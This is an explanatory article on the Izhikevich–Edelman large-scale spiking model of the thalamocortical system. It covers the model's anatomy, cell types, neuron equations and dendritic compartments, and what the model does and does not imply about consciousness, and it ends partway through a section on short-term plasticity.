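# The Izhikevich–Edelman thalamocortical model: its self-generated activity and what it implies about consciousness

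## The model in outline and the background it assumes

The Izhikevich–Edelman model is a computer simulation of the mammalian thalamocortical system, which consists of the cortex, the thalamus and the fibres that link them in both directions. Eugene Izhikevich, a specialist in nonlinear mathematics, and Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work in immunology before turning to the brain, built it at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, which Edelman directed. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) reported a network of one million simulated neurons of 22 basic types, with almost half a billion synapses. The model combines data from three species. Its overall shape and long-distance wiring come from a scan of a human brain, its local circuits from reconstructed cells in the visual cortex of cats, and the firing behaviour of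 its individual cells from recordings of rat neurons.

Izhikevich and Edelman describe four results. After a period of random noise and learning had adjusted its synapses, the network kept firing without outside input. Adding or removing a single spike changed the state of the entire simulated cortex in less than half a second. Waves of activity travelled across the cortical surface, and different regions settled into rhythms at frequencies also seen in human recordings. Over minutes, activity in distant regions rose and fell together or in opposition, much as it does in scans of people at rest. (Neuroscientists call such statistical links functional connectivity, to distinguish them from physical wiring.) These results are interesting because they arose from the cells, connections and learning rules that Izhikevich and Edelman specified, without being explicitly built in.

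A year later, Izhikevich (2009) presented the same network in *Large scale model of the human brain*. The title overstates the model's scale, since the network has only a million neurons. The human cortex alone has about 16 billion (*The uniqueness of the human brain*), or roughly 16,000 for every neuron in the model. However, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2025) notes that there are still few models of the human cortex that represent individual cells.

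### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out through another fibre, the axon. The cell pumps ions across its outer membrane, which maintains a small voltage between its inside and outside. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. When it rises far enough, the cell fires a spike, or action potential, in which the voltage jumps and drops back within a millisecond or two. Neurons are typically quiet for long periods and then fire one spike or a short burst, as Izhikevich explained in an Xconomy interview, *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich* (2013).

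The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the narrow junctions where one neuron meets the next. There it triggers the release of a chemical, the transmitter, which changes the receiving cell's voltage. An excitatory synapse brings that cell closer to firing, and an inhibitory synapse works against firing. One excitatory signal is usually much too weak to make the next cell fire, so several have to arrive close together. Whether a network stays active therefore depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition. With too little excitation, each round of spikes triggers fewer spikes than the last until the network goes silent, while with too little inhibition, the firing can grow out of control.

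Synapses also change with use. The model's long-term learning rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the order in which its two sides fire. STDP needs the time of each spike, which many simpler brain models lack because they track only the average firing rate of a group of cells. In support of tracking spike times, Izhikevich told Xconomy that 100 neurons that each fire once in a second can produce more than 10<sup>160</sup> timing patterns, all with the same average firing rate. This does not show that a brain uses all those patterns. But studying the effect of one extra spike requires a simulation with individual spikes.

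### The cortex, the thalamus and ways of recording them

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. In humans it covers about 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres and is 2.6 millimetres thick on average, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period*. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface inwards, which differ in their cells and in where those cells send their fibres. The main excitatory cells are pyramidal neurons. Many of them have a long dendrite that reaches towards the surface and an axon that may run to a distant part of the brain. The white matter lies under the cortex and contains the long fibres that connect its regions.

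The thalamus sits deep in the middle of the brain. Most sensory signals pass through it on their way to the cortex, and the cortex sends a great many fibres back. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, a magazine feature for which Edelman gave an interview, Friedman (2009) writes that the thalamus also drives the cortex into and out of sleep and through different levels of alertness. Friedman adds that a vegetative state results when the thalamus and cortex lose contact.

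Nobody can record every neuron in a living brain. Experimenters using electrodes could record a few hundred at once around 2008 and can now record several thousand, according to a review of progress towards brain emulation (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). So most of what physiologists know about the activity of whole regions comes from signals that lump many cells together, three of which matter for the model.

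The local field potential is the voltage that a fine electrode picks up in the tissue between cells. It mostly reflects synaptic currents in the surrounding population. When an excitatory synapse opens, positive ions flow into the cell and the nearby electrode registers a dip. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up related currents from the scalp. *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI* explains that EEG can detect them because pyramidal cells stand parallel, so their small currents add up to a source strong enough to measure from a distance. The layers of cortex and the skull weaken the signal on the way, and *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* estimates that local field potentials are typically ten times larger than their EEG counterparts. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is even less direct, since it detects changes in blood oxygen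 that follow neural activity by seconds.

A modeller has a record of every spike in a simulation and works in the opposite direction from an experimenter, computing from the simulated cells what an electrode or scanner would have recorded. Izhikevich and Edelman needed this step to compare their network with human data. A match can prove only so much, because very different patterns of firing can produce the same field potential. A simulated rhythm at the right frequency is therefore stronger evidence that the network as a whole behaves like cortex than that its individual cells behave like real ones.

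### Why the thalamocortical system

Izhikevich and Edelman started with the thalamocortical system because it is "necessary for human consciousness". If human consciousness depends on signals between the cortex and thalamus, then a model of those signals is a sensible place to try out ideas about how consciousness arises. But this doesn't show that a system with such signals is conscious, since oxygen is also necessary for human consciousness and is clearly not enough to produce it.

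Izhikevich and Edelman put testing such ideas last on their list of future uses for the model, and they expect it to happen "eventually". The earlier items are simulating strokes and tumours, using brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease as new wiring diagrams, and studying the effects of drugs and the part that sleep plays in learning. In 2008 they said they were calibrating the model and checking how closely its activity resembles that of real cortex when signals come in. Edelman hoped for a conscious artifact one day, but he and Izhikevich do not say in the paper that this model is conscious or close to it.

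The project's application for supercomputer time, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, is a little bolder about the motive. It lists how the combined activity of millions of neurons leads to consciousness among the things that neuroscience cannot yet explain. The plan was to study the model "as a neurophysiologist would do with an animal subject", by stimulating it and recording what happened. The model is appealing because the experimenter can switch off all noise or move one spike and then run the same second again, which is impossible with an animal.

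In *Why build a virtual brain?*, Colombo (2016) argues that most large simulations can at best fit existing data and display properties that do not reduce to those of single components, and cites the 2008 model as an example. Colombo draws on the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini's worry that putting biological detail, much of it unknown, into a vast circuit is unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes. This seems right as a complaint about intelligence, since the 2008 results involve no task and do not explain how an animal recognises a face. But Colombo allows that such simulations may help to explain the physical behaviour of networks of neurons, and whether a network with roughly this anatomy can keep itself active is a question about that behaviour.

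### The forerunners of 1997 and 2004

The Neurosciences Institute had been building brain models for some two decades, and two of them lead directly to this one. *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system* (Lumer, Edelman and Tononi, 1997) simulated cortical layers and the loops between cortex and thalamus, and studied how these produce fast synchronous rhythms. A companion paper that year shifted the timing of spikes to find out what the synchrony did, a precursor of the one-spike experiment of 2008. Tononi and Edelman later developed the idea that consciousness depends on a shifting cluster of thalamocortical activity, which they called the dynamic core. Izhikevich and Edelman group the 1997 model with Blue Brain, Henry Markram's detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, and criticize the whole group for concentrating on local circuits and leaving out multiple cortical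 regions, the connections between them and synaptic plasticity.

In 2004 Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Edelman published the second forerunner, a network of 100,000 spiking neurons. It had the plasticity, in the form of STDP, as well as realistic axonal delays and both local and long-range two-way connections of the sort Edelman called reentrant. Its anatomy was very simple, with the neurons in a single layer on the surface of a sphere (Obeid Lab, *Lecture 11*, 2011). The network needed occasional stimulation from random noise. With it, the neurons sorted themselves into fairly stable groups whose members tended to fire in a set sequence. Izhikevich and Edelman credit the same kind of time-locked firing with keeping the 2008 network active after they turned the noise off.

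The 1997 model had layers and a thalamus but could not learn, and the 2004 model could learn but had no layers. According to the grant application, the new model was to keep every feature of the earlier work and add the detailed cortical circuitry that anatomists had recently catalogued in cats, long-distance wiring from human brain imaging, and neurons made of several compartments, each a piece of the cell with its own voltage. Izhikevich's compact equations for a spiking neuron, published in 2003, kept the computation manageable.

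### The 100-billion-neuron run of 2005

Accounts of Izhikevich's work sometimes confuse the 2008 model with a much larger simulation that he finished on October 27, 2005. The earlier simulation had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) synapses, and one second of its activity took 50 days to compute on 27 processors, more than four million times slower than real time. It produced alpha and gamma rhythms and moving clusters of cells in active and quiet states, according to Izhikevich's announcement, which is preserved in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. But it was a simpler model with no plasticity, and the institute presented it, in a text that Gruber (2013) reproduces, as a benchmark of the computing resources that a model the size of the human brain would need. Colombo thinks large simulations are good for this kind of knowledge about computers. "The size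 of the human brain" refers to the number of neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain, with most of them outside the cortex. The simulated sheet of cortex measured 30 by 30 centimetres, about half the human area, so if most of the simulated neurons were in it, they were packed roughly ten times too densely. The run has almost no bearing on self-sustained activity because it covered only one second and had no plasticity, whereas the 2008 network ran for half an hour of model time with plasticity switched on before Izhikevich and Edelman removed the noise.

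### Hardware and running time

The 2008 model ran on a Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary computers networked to work as one machine. It had 60 processors running at 3 gigahertz, each with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Edelman told Friedman that the cluster stood seven feet high and weighed 250 to 300 pounds. Setting up a network of one million neurons took about ten minutes, and each second of model time then took about one minute to compute, in steps of less than a millisecond. According to Obeid Lab, the 2004 model had run at the same pace on one 1-gigahertz Pentium. The extra hardware allowed the 2008 model to have ten times as many neurons, with far more detail in each.

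At one minute of computing per second of model time, simulating an hour takes two and a half days. The grant application gives ten days for an hour with the same million neurons, on what looks like the same cluster (30 machines with two processors each). Neither document explains the fourfold difference. Faster code is one possible reason, since the application also mentions plans to optimise the program.

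Long runs took a lot of computing time on either figure, so Izhikevich and Edelman ran the network for one hour of model time, half with noise and half without, and started most of their other simulations from its final state. Most of the published results therefore describe one trained network rather than a sample of networks that started out differently. The application also states that the group had so far modelled ongoing activity "only during sleep", and that finding settings that resemble other brain states would take extensive exploration, for which they requested time on a cluster of 1,024 machines.

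## Anatomy: white matter, cortical layers and thalamic nuclei

No single species supplies all the data needed to model a whole cortex. Researchers can scan a living person's white matter, but they cannot dye that person's neurons and slice the brain to trace them. Much of what they know about how individual cells fire comes from rats. Modellers therefore combine data from several species, as Izhikevich and Edelman did with human, cat and rat data, and Friedman calls the resulting models "chimeric". The human data came from diffusion tensor imaging (DTI), a scan that estimates the course of white-matter fibres from the movement of water. The rat recordings came from tissue kept alive in a dish.

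Friedman defends this practice by arguing that the basics of the nervous system are similar enough across mammals. That is probably true of the broad plan. But no animal has this particular brain, so when the model's activity differs from a recording, it is hard to tell whether part of the wiring is wrong or the recording comes from the wrong species.

### The cortical surface and its long-distance fibres

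Water in the brain diffuses more easily along a bundle of axons than across it. A DTI scanner measures diffusion in several directions within each voxel, a small cube of tissue, and software summarises the measurements as a tensor, a symmetric three-by-three matrix *D*. The eigenvector *v* of *D* with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which water diffuses most easily, and the software takes this as the direction of the fibres in that voxel.

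Izhikevich and Edelman had scans of two people, one of them Izhikevich. They placed the cell bodies of the model neurons at cortical surface coordinates taken from the imaging data, so the model has the folds of a human cortex and includes all its areas. They then traced the white matter with an algorithm called TensorLine, which follows the local fibre direction from one point to the next, and used the traced paths to connect individual neurons in one area to target neurons in others.

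Izhikevich and Edelman acknowledge that their method "inevitably missed" small bundles, because a voxel is far larger than an axon and averages out the signal from a thin bundle. Tracing software also reports connections that do not exist, often where several bundles run through the same narrow passage and the software follows the wrong one out.

DTI also can't show which way a fibre carries signals. If *v* is an eigenvector of *D*, so is −*v*, and water moves equally easily in both directions along an axon. A scan can therefore suggest that two areas are linked, but not that each sends signals to the other. Reentry, Edelman's term for the continuing exchange of signals between areas over parallel two-way connections, requires both directions, so evidence for them has to come from another source.

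DTI also can't identify the layer in which a fibre starts or ends. In real cortex, fibres from early sensory areas to later ones typically start in the upper layers, and many of those that run back start in the deep layers. Izhikevich and Edelman had layer-by-layer figures from the cat for the share of each cell's synapses that come from other cortical areas, but this single set of figures came from one visual area and can't reproduce the differences between forward and backward connections across the whole cortex.

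*Using Diffusion Tractography to Predict Cortical Connection Strength and Distance* (Donahue, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2016) tested how accurate the tracing is where it does find a connection, by comparing it with tracer injections in monkeys. Axon endings at the injection site take up the tracer, which travels back to the cell bodies, so a count of the stained cells shows which areas send fibres to the site and how many. Across pairs of areas, the logarithms of the two measures of connection strength had a correlation of 0.59, twice the figure from an earlier comparison. The scans therefore accounted for about a third of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35). These were high-quality scans of two dead brains, and a scan of a living person in the 2000s was probably less accurate. Results that depend on the overall pattern of the model's wiring are therefore more reliable than results about a particular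 pair of areas.

Some later modellers have used tracer data instead. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex*, built a wiring map of 32 areas in one hemisphere of the macaque monkey from tracer data, because they considered it more reliable than diffusion imaging for long-distance connections. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* describes the procedure. The map includes a directed connection if tracer studies have reported it. The number of synapses depends on the fraction of stained cells in the sending area or, where nobody has measured this, on the distance between the areas, since connections become exponentially sparser with distance. The layers of origin are derived from the proportion of stained cells in the upper layers. Where that proportion is unknown, it is estimated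 from the difference in cell density between the two areas, using a fitted relation. The last step is to work out which cell types receive the synapses in each layer.

The map by Schmidt and colleagues supplies the direction and layers that DTI lacks, but much of it is estimated, because they had direct data on the layers where fibres end for only 29 percent of the connections. It also leaves out the thalamus and the fibres between the hemispheres, both of which a model of the whole thalamocortical system needs. Tracers can't be used in humans, because the method requires killing the animal and slicing its brain. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* therefore uses DTI and chooses the layers from regularities found in other species.

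### Scaling, delays and the number of synapses

After tracing the fibres, Izhikevich and Edelman divided all distances by four to bring the density of neurons closer to that of animal cortices. This left a cortex 40 millimetres across with its proportions unchanged. One million neurons spread over the 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres of a human cortex would give only five or six per square millimetre. Dividing lengths by four divides the area by 16, which raises the density to between 80 and 100 per square millimetre, or slightly less because some of the neurons are in the thalamus.

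The 2008 model's cortex is still very sparse. *Hybrid scheme for modeling local field potentials from point-neuron networks* (Hagen, Dahmen and colleagues, 2015) used a full-density model of visual cortex, with about 78,000 neurons under one square millimetre. By that standard, the 2008 model has roughly one neuron for every 800 to 1,000 in real cortex. The model is also scaled down in size, so one centimetre on its surface in the results corresponds to four centimetres on the scanned brain.

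The length of each fibre determined how long a spike took to travel along it, up to 20 milliseconds. A spike that crossed the full 40 millimetres in that time would be moving at two metres per second. Many network models leave out such delays or give every connection the same one. With varied delays, spikes from two neurons that fire at different times can reach a third at the same time, if the earlier spike has further to go. The network can therefore respond to particular sequences of firing as well as to simultaneous firing, and Izhikevich and Edelman's explanation of how it stays active depends on such sequences.

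The model neurons also have far fewer synapses than real ones. The 2008 model has almost half a billion synapses for one million neurons, or just under 500 each. Friedman gives half a billion synapses for ten million neurons, which would be only 50 each, but Izhikevich and Edelman ran most of their simulations with one million neurons, though they tested networks of up to ten million. Schmidt and colleagues cite measurements of 2,300 and 5,600 synapses per neuron in the visual cortex of monkeys and adopt the average, 3,950. By that average, a neuron in the 2008 model has about an eighth as many synapses as a real one in that area. The newer human model has 43 billion synapses for 3.5 million neurons, or about 12,000 each.

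This reduction could change how the network behaves. If a neuron receives *K* independent inputs of equal strength, the random fluctuations in their sum, relative to its average, are proportional to 1/√*K*, so they are about 2.8 times larger with 500 inputs than with 3,950. Each input also has to be stronger for the neuron to fire at a normal rate. Other things being equal, a single spike therefore probably has a larger effect in the model than in a cortex with the full number of synapses.

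### The circuit from cat visual cortex

The wiring within each patch of cortex comes from Binzegger, Douglas and Martin (2004), *A quantitative map of the circuit of cat primary visual cortex*. They made three-dimensional reconstructions of 39 neurons and incoming thalamic fibres that experimenters had recorded from and stained in living cats. Each reconstruction represented a whole type of cell and showed how much dendrite and how many boutons (the small swellings on an axon where it forms synapses) that type has in each layer. The number of cells of each type came from earlier publications.

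Binzegger and colleagues then had to decide which cells connect to which. They assumed that axons form synapses in proportion to the dendrite available around them, a principle known as Peters' rule, with a few known exceptions. If one cell type supplies a tenth of the boutons in a layer, then roughly a tenth of the synapses on any dendrite there come from that type. Hagen and colleagues, who reused the version of the data that Izhikevich and Edelman published, write the result as

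*k<sub>yxL</sub>* = *p<sub>yxL</sub>* · *k<sub>yL</sub>*

where *k<sub>yL</sub>* is the number of synapses that a cell of type *y* receives in layer *L*, *p<sub>yxL</sub>* is the fraction of them that come from cells of type *x*, and *k<sub>yxL</sub>* is the resulting number of synapses from *x*. Adding up the layers gives the total number of synapses from *x* on one cell of type *y*. The finished map has very few strong excitatory pathways and many weak ones, each of which may supply only a few percent of a neuron's excitatory synapses.

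When Binzegger and colleagues compared the totals in their 2004 map with independent counts made under the electron microscope, the reconstructed cells accounted for only 30 percent of the excitatory synapses in layer 6. Martin and Sägesser (2024), in *A strong direct link from the layer 3/4 border to layer 6*, looked for the source of the other 70 percent by injecting a tracer into layer 6 of ten cats. In the seven cats they used for this comparison, about 81 percent of the stained cells were in the same visual area as the injection rather than in distant areas. Many were at the border of layers 3 and 4, from which nobody had described a strong projection to layer 6. Layer 3 alone contained 41 percent of the stained cells within the area, whereas in the 2004 map layers 2 and 3 together supplied only 10 percent of the layer 6 synapses with a known source.

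The 2008 model therefore uses a map of connections that badly underestimates the pathway from the upper layers to layer 6, the deepest. Layer 6 contains many of the cells that send fibres back to the thalamus, so the error affects the loop between cortex and thalamus as well as the local circuit. None of the 2008 results obviously depends on this pathway, but nobody has rerun the model with it corrected, so it is hard to say how much difference that would make.

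Izhikevich and Edelman made a bigger simplification by using essentially the same circuit for every area of the cortex, which is a common practice. In a review of how far circuits found in the primary sensory areas apply elsewhere, Douglas and Martin (2004) note that, for historical reasons, most biologically defensible circuit models rely heavily on the visual cortex of cats and primates. There are good arguments that cortical areas share a basic plan, and Schmidt and colleagues also start from a single local circuit, compiled mainly from cat and rat data.

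But visual cortex is an odd template for the rest of the cortex. Schmidt and colleagues rank cortical areas by how distinct their layers are and how thick layer 4 is. Primary visual cortex ranks highest, and the lowest-ranked areas have no layer 4. Neuron density also tends to rise with rank. Schmidt and colleagues adjusted the number of cells in each layer of each area accordingly, while the 2008 model has a visual-style layer 4 even in regions where the real one is thin or absent.

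An advantage of the uniform circuit is that local wiring can't be the reason two regions of the model behave differently. Izhikevich and Edelman use this to argue that regional differences in rhythm come largely from the white matter. The argument is sound for the model, but in a real brain the local circuits also differ between regions.

### The 22 cell types

Izhikevich and Edelman used the naming scheme of the cat map, which sorts cortical cells by shape, by the layer of the cell body and, for some excitatory cells, by the layer where the axon mostly ends. The code p stands for pyramidal cells and ss for spiny stellate cells, which are star-shaped excitatory cells of layer 4. For instance, a p6(L4) cell is a pyramidal cell in layer 6 whose local axon mainly targets layer 4. The inhibitory cells are either basket cells (b), which typically form synapses on or near the cell bodies of their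 targets, or non-basket cells (nb), a mixed group. Layers 2 and 3 count as one layer.

| Location | Role | Types | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Excitatory | Pyramidal: p2/3, p4, p5(L5/6), p5(L2/3), p6(L5/6), p6(L4); spiny stellate: ss4(L2/3), ss4(L4) | 8 |
| Cortex | Inhibitory | Basket: b2/3, b4, b5, b6; non-basket: nb1, nb2/3, nb4, nb5, nb6 | 9 |
| Thalamus | Excitatory | Specific relay cells, nonspecific relay cells | 2 |
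| Thalamus | Inhibitory | Specific interneurons, nonspecific interneurons, reticular cells | 3 |

The model's 22 cell types are a coarse division. *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* describes the Blue Brain circuit of rat cortex as having 55 types by shape and 207 by shape and electrical behaviour, though that circuit covers only about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of tissue. Izhikevich and Edelman's non-basket group combines several kinds of cell that anatomists distinguish, including Martinotti and double-bouquet cells, and outside layer 1 they all have the same basic firing type. This simplification is reasonable for studying activity across the whole cortex, but it makes the model a poor guide to what any one kind of inhibitory cell does.

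### The thalamus

The thalamus is a collection of nuclei, or groups of cells, and the model has three kinds. Specific nuclei relay a particular kind of signal to a particular part of the cortex. For example, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) passes signals from the eyes to the primary visual cortex. Nonspecific nuclei project widely across the cortex and are not tied to a single sense. The reticular nucleus is a thin sheet of inhibitory cells around the thalamus. It sends no fibres to the cortex, but it receives branches of the fibres that run between thalamus and cortex in both directions, and it inhibits the relay cells. Many thalamic rhythms depend on this arrangement, because the inhibition can silence relay cells and leave them ready to fire a burst when it wears off.

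Izhikevich and Edelman gave the specific and nonspecific nuclei their own excitatory and inhibitory cells, but modelled the axons and projection patterns of all the thalamic neurons on those of the LGN. LGN axons branch densely in layer 4 of the visual cortex and send minor branches to upper layer 6, as Martin and Sägesser describe. This pattern suits a relay of visual signals but fits nonspecific nuclei poorly, because their axons typically spread over much larger regions and often end in the upper layers. The cat map contained no better pattern, since its only thalamic fibres were two types from the LGN.

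The model therefore has nonspecific nuclei, but their axons are patterned on those of a specific nucleus. This limits its use for testing theories that give nonspecific nuclei a special role in waking or consciousness, because those theories depend on how widely the nuclei's fibres spread. Better data are now available from *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping* (Fan, Scott and colleagues, 2026), which mapped the projections of individual cells in mice and marmosets. The division into specific and nonspecific cells is also too simple, since many thalamic neurons have axons with features of both.

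The thalamus is the only structure below the cortex that Izhikevich and Edelman model explicitly. They simulate the effects of dopamine, which is involved in reward, and acetylcholine, which is involved in arousal, without modelling the wiring of the brainstem. Friedman writes that the simulation also includes circuitry of the hippocampus, which is crucial for long-term memory, but none of the model's 22 cell types is hippocampal.

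## Neurons, dendrites and synapses: the equations

To run the simulation, Izhikevich and Edelman had to specify how each cell responds to its inputs as well as how the cells are connected, because the same signal can make one cell fire and leave another silent. They also had to specify how each synapse changes with use. They used the same kind of equations for every part of every neuron, with different parameters for different types of cell.

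### The neuron model

The equations describe a voltage, *v*, and a second quantity, *u*, that follows it more slowly:

*C* d*v*/d*t* = *k*(*v* − *v<sub>r</sub>*)(*v* − *v<sub>t</sub>*) − *u* + *I*

d*u*/d*t* = *a*[*b*(*v* − *v<sub>r</sub>*) − *u*]

When *v* reaches a peak value, *v*<sub>peak</sub>, the program records a spike, sets *v* to *c* and adds *d* to *u*. *Dynamical Systems in Neuroscience* (Izhikevich, 2007) gives the following values for a regular-spiking cell, the most common type of excitatory neuron in the cortex.

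| Symbol | Meaning | Regular-spiking value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Voltage across the membrane | varies |
| *u* | Recovery variable, the sum of the slow currents | varies |
| *I* | Current from synapses, neighbouring compartments or an electrode | input |
| *C* | Capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount | 100 pF |
| *k* | Strength of the fast currents | 0.7 pA/mV² |
| *v<sub>r</sub>* | Resting voltage | −60 mV |
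| *v<sub>t</sub>* | Instantaneous threshold | −40 mV |
| *a* | Rate at which *u* adjusts | 0.03 per ms |
| *b* | Sensitivity of *u* to the voltage | −2 pA/mV |
| *v*<sub>peak</sub> | Top of the spike | 35 mV |
| *c* | Voltage after the spike | −50 mV |
| *d* | Increase in *u* after each spike | 100 pA |

The term *k*(*v* − *v<sub>r</sub>*)(*v* − *v<sub>t</sub>*) generates the spike. It is zero at −60 and −40 mV, negative between them and positive above −40. A small push from rest therefore dies away, while a push past −40 mV makes the voltage rise faster and faster. The voltage would reach infinity in a finite time, so the model needs a peak value at which to reset it. In a real neuron, potassium ions flowing out of the cell bring the voltage back down.

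The recovery variable makes the cell's response depend on its recent past. Each spike adds 100 pA to *u*, which opposes the next spike, and the effect fades with a time constant of 1/*a*, or about 33 milliseconds. If the input stays constant, *u* builds up over the first few spikes and the intervals between them lengthen.

Many programs, including the neural network simulation library described in *PyGeNN*, use an older form of the first equation, with 0.04*v*² + 5*v* + 140 − *u* + *I* on the right-hand side. With *b* = 0.2, this is the same model with a resting voltage of −70 mV and an instantaneous threshold of −55 mV, as multiplying out 0.04(*v* + 70)(*v* + 55) and shifting *u* by 14 shows.

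### The smallest current that makes a cell fire

Suppose an experimenter injects a constant current *I* into the regular-spiking cell. If the cell settles down, neither *v* nor *u* is changing, so *u* = −2(*v* + 60). Substituting this into the first equation and writing *x* for *v* + 60 gives

0.7*x*² − 12*x* + *I* = 0

This quadratic has two solutions when 12² is greater than 4 × 0.7 × *I*. The lower one is the resting state, and the upper one is unstable, so the voltage moves away from it in either direction. As *I* increases, the two solutions approach each other and merge at *I* = 144/2.8 ≈ 51.4 pA and a voltage of about −51.4 mV. Izhikevich had aimed for 50 pA and rounded the parameters. At any larger current, the cell has no resting state and fires repeatedly. Just above 51.4 pA, the voltage still changes slowly near −51 mV before each spike, so the cell can fire very slowly.

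For cells with a negative *b* the general formula is

*I*<sub>min</sub> = [*k*(*v<sub>t</sub>* − *v<sub>r</sub>*) + *b*]² / 4*k*

The example also shows why the threshold varies. If the current rises very slowly, the resting voltage rises to −51.4 mV and the cell then fires. A very brief pulse from rest, with no other input, has to push the voltage to about −40 mV to trigger a spike. If *u* is 100 pA because the cell has just fired, the voltage keeps rising by itself only above about −34 mV. In simpler integrate-and-fire models, a neuron fires whenever its voltage reaches a preset value. The Izhikevich model also has a preset value, *v*<sub>peak</sub>, but the spike is already under way when the voltage reaches it.

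### Firing types

In the 2008 model, the excitatory cortical cells are regular-spiking, although some fire bursts when input arrives on their dendrites. Basket cells are fast-spiking and can sustain a high, nearly constant rate. Non-basket cells in layer 1 are late-spiking, so they respond to a steady current only after a long delay. Those in the other layers are low-threshold spiking. Their firing slows down like that of regular-spiking cells, but they can also fire a rebound spike when inhibition ends.

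*Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, an abstract submitted in December 2004, states that the two equations can reproduce the activity of all known types of neocortical and thalamic neurons, quantitatively as well as qualitatively. This is a little too strong if it means the equations exactly as written above. If *u* depended linearly on voltage, a simulated fast-spiking cell would fire rebound spikes, which real ones do not. In the book, Izhikevich therefore replaces the line with a curve that is flat below −55 mV and, above that voltage, rises with the cube of the difference. He also gives the late-spiking cell an extra dendritic compartment that takes about 100 milliseconds to charge. These changes are modest, but they were made by hand to fit each type.

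Cells of the same type also differ. To match one regular-spiking cell from rat motor cortex, Izhikevich used a capacitance of 30 pF instead of 100 pF and a *k* of 3 instead of 0.7. By the formula above, that cell needs about 125 pA to fire steadily, more than twice as much as the standard cell. Izhikevich and Edelman assigned parameters by cell type, so their model leaves out this variation.

### Dendrites made of compartments

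A pyramidal cell is much too long to have a single voltage. Modellers divide such a cell into compartments and let current flow between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages. The input to a compartment is then

*I* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *G<sub>j</sub>*(*v<sub>j</sub>* − *v*) + *I*<sub>syn</sub>

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is the voltage of neighbour *j*, *G<sub>j</sub>* is the conductance of the link to it, and *I*<sub>syn</sub> is the current from the compartment's own synapses. In the 2008 model the dendritic compartments follow the same spiking equations as the cell body, so they can produce spikes of their own.

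Each neuron has one compartment for the cell body and at least one for each cortical layer reached by its apical dendrite, which runs towards the surface. The program adds compartments during set-up so that none has more than 40 synapses. A neuron with the average of almost 500 synapses therefore needs about 13 compartments or more, and the whole network has tens of millions of compartments. This rule bases the number of compartments on the number of synapses rather than on the length of dendrite in a reconstructed cell. This is convenient, but it affects which synapses share a compartment and can act together.

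One excitatory input usually raises the local voltage by less than 10 mV and the cell body's by less than 1 mV, because the current weakens along the way. If three or four synapses at maximum strength are active together in the same compartment, they can set off a dendritic spike, which may travel to the cell body and make the cell fire a spike or a burst. The same inputs are less effective when they arrive in different compartments, so the neuron's response depends on where inputs arrive as well as how many there are.

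Izhikevich shows this in a 47-compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, using two inputs that each raise the local voltage by 12 mV:

- When the inputs arrived in two neighbouring branches, neither branch fired, and the voltage at the cell body rose by only 0.15 mV.
- When both arrived in the same branch, they set off a dendritic spike, but it died out before reaching the cell body, where the voltage rose by 1.5 mV.
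- When Izhikevich repeated this with a weak background current of 60 pA into every compartment, the dendritic spike travelled all the way to the cell body.

The background current raised the voltage by just 2.5 mV. In a network, that current comes from other cells, so their activity can determine whether a local coincidence has any effect outside its own branch. Spikes can also travel from the cell body into the dendrites. In the same model, a burst at the cell body spread up the apical dendrite only after Izhikevich added a background current of 70 pA. Some theories of consciousness give this coupling between dendrite and cell body a central role.

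The dendritic parameters have weaker support than those of the cell body. Izhikevich could use measured properties of cell bodies, such as the smallest current that makes the cell fire. No such measurements were available for the dendrite of an intrinsically bursting cell, a type that begins its response with a burst, so Izhikevich fed a recorded cell-body voltage into a model dendrite and adjusted the parameters until the simulated dendritic spike looked like the recorded one. This is a reasonable start, but many different sets of parameters might pass such a test, and they could differ in how many coincident inputs a dendritic spike requires.

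### Synaptic currents

The synaptic current in the model is the sum of the currents from four kinds of receptor. Each kind opens channels with conductance *g* that pull the voltage *v* towards a reversal potential *E*, so its current is *g*(*E* − *v*).

AMPA and NMDA receptors respond to the excitatory transmitter glutamate. According to Dayan and Abbott (2000), both have a reversal potential of around 0 mV, but AMPA currents start and stop quickly while NMDA currents last much longer. NMDA channels also depend on voltage, because magnesium ions block them at rest and leave when the membrane is partly depolarised. As a result, inputs that arrive close together have a greater effect. The other two receptors respond to the inhibitory transmitter GABA. GABA<sub>A</sub> receptors let chloride through and act fairly fast, while GABA<sub>B</sub> receptors produce a slower and longer potassium current.

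At −60 mV, an AMPA conductance of 1 nanosiemens produces a current of 1 × 60 = 60 pA. This is more than the 51.4 pA that makes the regular-spiking cell fire, but the channels close too soon for one such input to fire the cell. The same conductance at an inhibitory synapse with a reversal potential of −65 mV, the figure Izhikevich uses in the book, produces only −5 pA. Such a synapse works mostly by holding the voltage near −65 mV when other inputs would otherwise raise it.

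### Short-term plasticity

A synapse that has just been active may be weaker or stronger for the next few hundred milliseconds. The model multiplies the conductance of each synapse by a factor *x*, which drifts back towards 1 between spikes:

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)/*τ<sub>x</sub>*

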